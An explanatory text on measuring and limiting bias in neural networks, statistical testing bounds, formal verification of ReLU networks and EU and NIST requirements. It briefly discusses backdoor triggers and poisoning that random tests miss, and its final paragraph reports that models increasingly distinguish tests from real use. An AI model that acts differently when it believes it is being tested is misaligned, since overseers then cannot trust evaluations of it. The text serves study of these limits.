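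Rebalancing only affects attributes that someone has labelled. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, used the COCO and imSitu photographs to test whether rebalancing those attributes is sufficient. Their measure, unlike the directional one, can detect amplification in perfectly balanced data. They trained a second network, the attacker, to guess a person's gender from the first network's outputs. They trained another attacker to guess gender from the correct labels, after adding random errors until the labels were as inaccurate as the first network's outputs. Amplification is the difference between the two attackers' accuracy.

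| Training data | Guessing from labels | Guessing from outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

After balancing, guessing gender from the labels was little better than guessing at random, which is right 50% of the time. Guesses from the outputs were still right more often than that, and amplification barely changed. Balancing also reduced accuracy, because it left only 27% of the COCO images.

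Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks used features nobody had labelled. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, a network may learn to associate children with cooking. If children also appear more often with women, the network will then predict cooking too often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training data. Consistent with this, an attacker could still guess gender 64% of the time on COCO after the researchers had blacked out the people in the images.

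The size of the amplification is less certain. The attackers received the network's raw scores but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Scores carry more information than labels, so part of the measured amplification may come from this difference in format.

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the gender information inside the network. They trained a critic to guess gender from the network's internal features, and trained the network to minimise

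loss on the task − λ × critic's loss

so that it learned features that help with the task but not with guessing gender. Amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu. The networks' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs up to 100, fell by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. By contrast, the limits that Zhao and colleagues had placed on output rates did not reduce this kind of amplification at all.

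Information about gender may remain even when a critic fails to predict it, because a better critic might succeed. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their measurements as lower bounds on how much the outputs reveal.

### Which cue is the misleading one?

All of these methods start from someone's judgment that gender or background should not matter. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that inputs and labels alone are not generally enough for an algorithm to work out which features should not matter.

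In their example, each image shows one of two shapes in one of two colours, and both features usually match the label:

| What matches the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two possible accounts produce exactly the table above when images from two sources are pooled. In the first, the shape determines the label, with 25% random errors, and the colour follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In the second, the colour determines the label, with 15% errors, and the shape follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative account exists for essentially any dataset of this kind.

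Knowing which source each image came from solves the problem here, if one assumes that the real feature is equally reliable in both. Lin and colleagues built both versions with handwritten digits and tested the networks on images where the misleading cue matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Test accuracy if shape is real | Test accuracy if colour is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
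| EIIL, which guesses the sources | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which is told the sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL looks like a successful debiasing method in the first column, but only because its built-in assumption happens to be right there.

Outside information can also come from pretraining. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy even on the group of birds its method classified least accurately, although the background matched the label in every training image. The method needs no labels for minority groups. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method uses models already trained on images and text and is designed to ignore backgrounds.

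Photographs of people often lack the necessary group labels. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* points out that the people shown rarely supply this information themselves, so most labels record how an annotator perceived them.

### Calibrated scores or equal error rates

Even with perfect group labels, a developer has to decide what "unbiased" means. Two reasonable requirements are that a risk score should mean the same thing in every group (calibration) and that errors should be equally common in every group. A score that makes any errors cannot meet both if the share of people with a positive label (the base rate) differs between groups.

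Suppose a tool gives defendants a score of either 80% or 20% for the risk of reoffending, and a court treats everyone with a score of 80% as high-risk. The scores are calibrated, because they match the actual rates in both groups:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| Score of 80% | 500, of whom 400 reoffend | 200, of whom 160 reoffend |
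| Score of 20% | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 800, of whom 160 reoffend |
| Wrongly high-risk, among those who do not reoffend | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |
| Wrongly low-risk, among those who reoffend | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

People in the first group who would not reoffend are more than three times as likely to be wrongly treated as high-risk as their counterparts in the second group. If the error rates were equalised, a score of 80% would mean a different risk in each group.

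Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that this conflict does not depend on how the tool works. They replace equal error rates with a more general condition, that people who reoffend should have the same average score, s₁, in both groups, and people who do not should have the same average score, s₀. The core of the argument is short. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, b:

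b × s₁ + (1 − b) × s₀ = b, and therefore s₀ / (1 − s₁) = b / (1 − b)

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so b must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s₁ = 1, s₀ = 0 and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

Chouldechova (2017) found the same conflict for yes-or-no answers. If v is the share of positive answers that are correct, then

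false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

If v and the false negative rate are the same in both groups but b differs, the false positive rates must differ. This explains much of the dispute over COMPAS, in which critics pointed to the tool's unequal error rates, defenders pointed to its calibration, and both were right. Calibration alone is also weak protection. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a review, notes that someone can make a manipulated score look calibrated by ignoring information about one group.

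### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Once a developer has defined failure, they can test for it. If a network fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that n randomly chosen inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This drops to 5% when pn = −ln(0.05), or about 3. So after n tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, this is 0.03%. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about 3 million tests.

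The bound is looser for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the 10,000 test inputs, it has only 100 tests, and a network that passed them all could still fail on 3% of inputs from that group. The validation set in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* has just 13 images from the smallest group of birds. A network that classified all 13 correctly could still be wrong about 21% of such images.

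Skews are harder to test for than failures because they only show up when one compares rates. If a developer tests a network on 1,000 people from each of two groups and it approves 40% of both, the 95% margin of error on the gap in approval rates is still about 4 percentage points.

The 3/n rule assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive in use, and that the developer has not used them to repair the network. An attacker breaks the first assumption by supplying a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain, so 10,000 passed tests provide no evidence about triggered inputs.

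### Proving a property of every input in a range

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tested. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a specification, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition the outputs must meet. For example, the specification might require that a certain photograph keep its label if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. The verifier proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

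Most verifiers handle ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum, and the specification is that it never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the specification. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. In either half, one neuron outputs zero and the other at most 1, so the sum never exceeds 1, which proves the specification for all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1.

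Each neuron can double the number of cases a verifier may have to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier for ReLU networks and tested it on ACAS Xu, small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), Reluplex temporarily allows a neuron's input and output not to match the ReLU function, repairs these mismatches step by step, and splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary.

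No known method avoids the explosion of cases in general. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check that clause:

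1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. Other neurons can count the satisfied clauses and detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Checking whether any input can make the network's output indicate that all clauses are satisfied is then the same as solving the 3-SAT puzzle. An efficient verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently. This is a worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify.

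### How large the verified networks are

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report what current verifiers can do. The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks differ enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that the specification covers |
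|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | One photograph with between one and all of its 150,528 pixel values changed |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One small image with each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 |
| ACAS Xu, for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements, such as another aircraft's position |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A region around the numerical codes of a reworded sentence |

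The winner's total score implies that it settled at least some of the 18 VGG-16 problems, but does not show whether these results were proofs or counterexamples. The sentence classifier's numerical codes come from a much larger language model, which the proof does not cover.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but reduces its accuracy. One such network in the competition classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A verifier could prove that it classifies 66.0% correctly under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

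Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, although the winner gave only one. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

### No proof without a specification

A proof covers only the property written in the specification. Someone worried about a trigger in the corner of a photograph could use a verifier to check every possible three-by-three-pixel patch there. But the proof would apply only to that corner of that photograph, and would not rule out a trigger like the hats that Khaddaj and colleagues pasted onto cats. A verifier can't check the specification "contains no backdoor", because it doesn't specify which inputs might be triggers or what the correct answers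 to them are.

Fairness is easier to specify for data in tables than for photographs. In a table, individual fairness can mean that changing only a person's recorded gender never changes the network's answer. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports proofs of individual fairness over the entire input space for networks at the start of training, though these networks were less accurate. It also tested the trained classifiers empirically. A network that meets this specification can still disadvantage women, for example by relying on an occupation that few men have. In a photograph, no single pixel records a person's gender, so there is no simple way to specify "the same photograph, but of a man".

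### What official documents require

Laws and official guidance generally call for reasonable effort instead of proof. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the training data of high-risk systems to be representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Providers must look for biases that could harm people's safety or rights and take appropriate measures against them. In exceptional cases, providers may process sensitive personal data for this purpose, which matters because most debiasing methods need group labels.

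Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs becoming new inputs. Neither article specifies which fairness criterion a system must meet or how many poisoned examples it must withstand.

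In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cautions that existing defences have limitations and lists theoretical limits on robustness among the open challenges. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a general-purpose model will behave in use. One reason is that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. When a model does this, even a large random sample of test questions would not justify applying the 3/n rule.
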